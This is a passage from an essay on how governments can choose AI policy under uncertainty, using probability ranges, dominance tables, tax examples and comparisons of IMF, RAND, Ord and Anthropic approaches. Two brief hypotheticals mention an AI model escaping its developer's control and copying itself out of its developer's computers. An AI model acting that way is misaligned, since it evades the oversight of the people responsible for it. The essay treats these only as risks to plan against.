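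A government can avoid this problem fairly easily. Legislators who know that both bills are coming can compare passing both, either one alone, or neither. Passing both is better than passing neither at every value of p, so they can rule out doing nothing without agreeing on p. They can also put both measures into one law. Unlike Sally, a government has good reasons to keep to its plans, because companies and other countries rely on them.

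Elga's argument also wouldn't give a legislature a single probability. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence might hold different exact probabilities, so even a parliament of perfectly rational members could face a range. Legislators should learn from the two bets to consider measures together, and not to reject every measure just because they could reasonably reject each one on its own.

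### Ruling options out without a full ranking

A range often leaves the ranking incomplete, but it can still exclude a policy if another policy does better at every probability in the range. Take the earlier choice between Accelerate, Prepare and Halt, where Prepare is best if the chance of hard alignment is between about 18% and 62.5%:

| Range for the chance of hard alignment | Policies ruled out | Policies left |
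|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | Halt | Accelerate, Prepare |
| 25% to 50% | Accelerate, Halt | Prepare |
| 30% to 80% | Accelerate | Prepare, Halt |
| 10% to 80% | None | All three |

A government that could agree only on a range of 10% to 40% would still have made progress, because it could stop debating a halt. If the range is 10% to 80%, the objection succeeds, at least for these three policies. It also succeeds against anyone who says the future is deeply uncertain but never gives a range.

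If more than one policy is left, the government needs a decision rule to choose between them, and people who take uncertainty seriously disagree about which rule to use. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* counts it as a mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact.

### Cluelessness about the long run

The hardest version of the ranking objection concerns effects over centuries. In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves was troubled by cases where people have specific reasons to expect large long-run benefits, other specific reasons to expect large harms, and no good way to weigh them against each other. She set aside unknown effects that are as likely to be good as bad, since these cancel out.

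A public agency that tests AI models could be such a case. It might catch a model that would have escaped control, but it might also reassure the public so well that support for a badly needed treaty disappears. Either effect could matter far more than anything the agency does in its first ten years. If estimates of the total effect run from terrible to wonderful both with and without the agency, then comparing the ranges rules out neither option. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes how this could leave us with no reason to think that most attempts to do good are good in expectation for the far future, or that they are bad or exactly neutral.

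A July 2026 forum post that borrows Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects probability ranges and so dismisses the worry that no action is better than any other from an impartial point of view. Exact probabilities make options comparable, but when the evidence is this thin, the comparison is unreliable because a slightly different guess could reverse it.

A better reply for a government is that it doesn't have to judge a law only by its effects on everyone who will ever live. It has particular duties to its citizens and their children, and it can estimate the effects on them a little more easily. But a planner who relies on this reply can claim that a measure helps in every outcome only for the next few decades. Other stances share the problem with the case-by-case stance. Someone who is sure that AGI will go well can't trace the effects of a subsidy over a thousand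 years either.

### Delay and the people who benefit from it

A politician who wants to do nothing can always ask for more evidence. Some people made a similar complaint about the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, calling it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs, as Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. Ball, who helped write the plan, thinks "no regrets" is the right approach for now because the measures are useful given what today's models can do. He doesn't think governments should plan around the effects of breakthroughs that haven't happened.

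Ball is cautious because early rules tend to lock in their writers' assumptions. SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, would have written into law thresholds for the computing power used in training. He thinks these were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

Ball's own record is a fairly good answer to the charge that caution is an excuse for delay. When he opposed SB 1047, he said AI models couldn't yet reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack well enough to justify the bill, and he publicly promised to change his position if they learned to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length. After trying it for a few weeks, Ball decided his condition had been met, and he later supported the bill's successor, SB 53. But he judged for himself whether the condition was met, and California didn't enact SB 53 until September 2025, a year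 after o1 appeared.

One of Ball's readers objected that inaction also locks a country in. Ball predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and more populist, so by the time a government learns which laws are good, it may be unable to pass them. Suppose a law would do 60 units of good if passed now and 90 if officials waited a year and wrote it better. If the chance of passing it falls from 80% to 50% during that year, waiting lowers the law's expected value from 48 to 45, so the government should act now.

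In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht shares both worries. Leicht argues that detailed policies for superintelligence are premature, and that knowing the subject is important isn't enough to decide what to do about it. But Leicht also expects AGI to disrupt politics through job losses, conflict between countries with and without access to it, and institutions that can't keep up. Leicht therefore recommends steps that can begin now to protect the ability to make good policy. Unions and political parties should start planning early for job losses, more countries should get access to advanced AI, and people who understand the technology should take jobs in government. This advice depends on there being some time between AGI and superintelligence, and Leicht says the argument doesn't apply to a sudden explosion in AI's abilities.

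Lobbying is a separate problem from delay. If the agreed range is 10% to 40%, both Accelerate and Prepare are still possible, and AI companies will probably push for Accelerate. A government can make this harder by choosing a tie-breaker before it sees the estimates, such as taking whichever remaining policy has the better worst-case score. It can also appoint people with no stake in the result to set the range. Companies would still try to influence the range, but they would have to argue for a number in public. The government gives up some discretion by committing to a rule.

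A firm view of the future also leaves policymakers plenty of discretion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Derek Thompson's support for "extraordinary" regulation is vague, and admit that they had to work out what his restrictions might involve. They ask people who want such measures where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. If nobody can name the limits, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the government's powers to keep growing as AI improves. Cowen's advice to "take the plunge" is no clearer, since a legislator could follow it and still not know whether to make companies report accidents.

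### Rallying the public and allies

A table of eight outcomes is harder to rally people around than a slogan like "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" or Trump's "whoever wins AI wins". This objection is serious when a policy requires large sacrifices. A worldwide halt would mean giving up the benefits of more advanced AI for years, and people may not accept that if their own government describes the danger as one possibility among several.

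But a message about one outcome can later lose the trust it gained. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets treated the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker would have no trouble understanding such a range if told that this AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

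A government can also send a clear message without making a forecast. NATO's members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on them all. The promise is easy to understand and has held the alliance together for decades, though it includes no prediction of who will attack whom. Countries could make a similar promise about AI. They could agree, for instance, that if one of them found that a model had copied itself out of its developer's computers, the others would search their own data centres for it within 24 hours. Allies need to know what a government will do, but they can often manage without knowing what it expects to happen. Predd and colleagues similarly hope to turn the polarised debate over AGI strategy into work on concrete plans.

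Promises of this kind probably won't inspire mass protests. A campaign for a halt will always be easier to build on certainty than on a range of possible outcomes, so a government that weighs each outcome may have to rely on others to create public pressure for drastic measures.

### Five questions to ask of a policy

Whether a stance is too vague depends on how someone has worked it out. Five questions help to check:

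1. Does it name the outcomes it considers?
2. Does it give them weights or ranges?
3. Does it rank the options, or exclude any?
4. Does it state what would change the policy?
5. Does it name who must act, and by when?

The table applies them to five of the approaches discussed. The IMF's row combines the workshop note by Barhoumi and colleagues with an earlier article in the IMF's magazine, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), by Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the workshop. Korinek recommends watching several indicators, including tests of how well AI does a wide range of work, to tell which future is arriving.

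| Approach | Outcomes | Weights or ranges | Options ranked or excluded | What would change it | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF's advice | Slow and fast adoption of AI | Treats both as plausible | Prefers policies that work in both | Korinek's indicators | Tax, monetary and financial authorities; its summary sets no dates |
| RAND's forecasting report, by Sarma and colleagues | Three disputes, over capability, adoption and takeoff | Rates the forecasting signals, not the outcomes | Prefers investments that are useful on any timeline | Observable triggers, which differ by policy area | Governments, starting with whatever is fastest |
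| AGI Rideout, by Frelinger and Mueller | Whatever course AGI takes | Puts avoiding disaster first, whatever the odds | Rejects both winning the race and slowing it as aims | RAND's summary names no trigger | The United States; the summary sets no dates |
| Ord's portfolio | Early or late arrival | Median of 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years | Moves some effort towards early arrival, without exact shares | No trigger | Governments, funders and career advisers; no dates |
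| Anthropic's scaling policy | Particular dangers, such as weapons and automated AI research | Judges the overall risk in regular reports | Requires a delay only in narrow conditions | Stated thresholds | Anthropic, with reports every three to six months |

Each approach gives some guidance but leaves gaps. Ord gives the clearest probabilities but doesn't say what should trigger action. Anthropic's policy has thresholds and a timetable, but it covers only one company, which judges for itself whether it has crossed the thresholds. A policy can also be clear on most of the questions and still be a mistake, as a permanent ban on superintelligence could be.

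The IMF and RAND write for many governments at once, so they can hardly say which minister should act by which date. A national ministry can fill that in. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that automation could shrink the revenue from taxes on wages. Suppose a finance ministry considers slow and fast adoption over the next five years, puts the chance of fast adoption between 25% and 60%, and gives its options these invented scores:

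| Option | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on wage taxes | 80 | 20 |
| Move gradually to other taxes | 70 | 60 |
| Replace wage taxes at once | 40 | 65 |

If q is the chance of fast adoption, the expected values are 80 − 60q, 70 − 10q and 40 + 25q. The gradual move is best whenever q is between 20% and about 86%, which covers the ministry's whole range, so the ministry can rule out the other two options. The same break-even points can trigger a review. An independent budget office could publish a new range every March, and if the range extended below 20% or above 86%, the finance minister would have 90 days to bring parliament a new tax plan or defend the old one.
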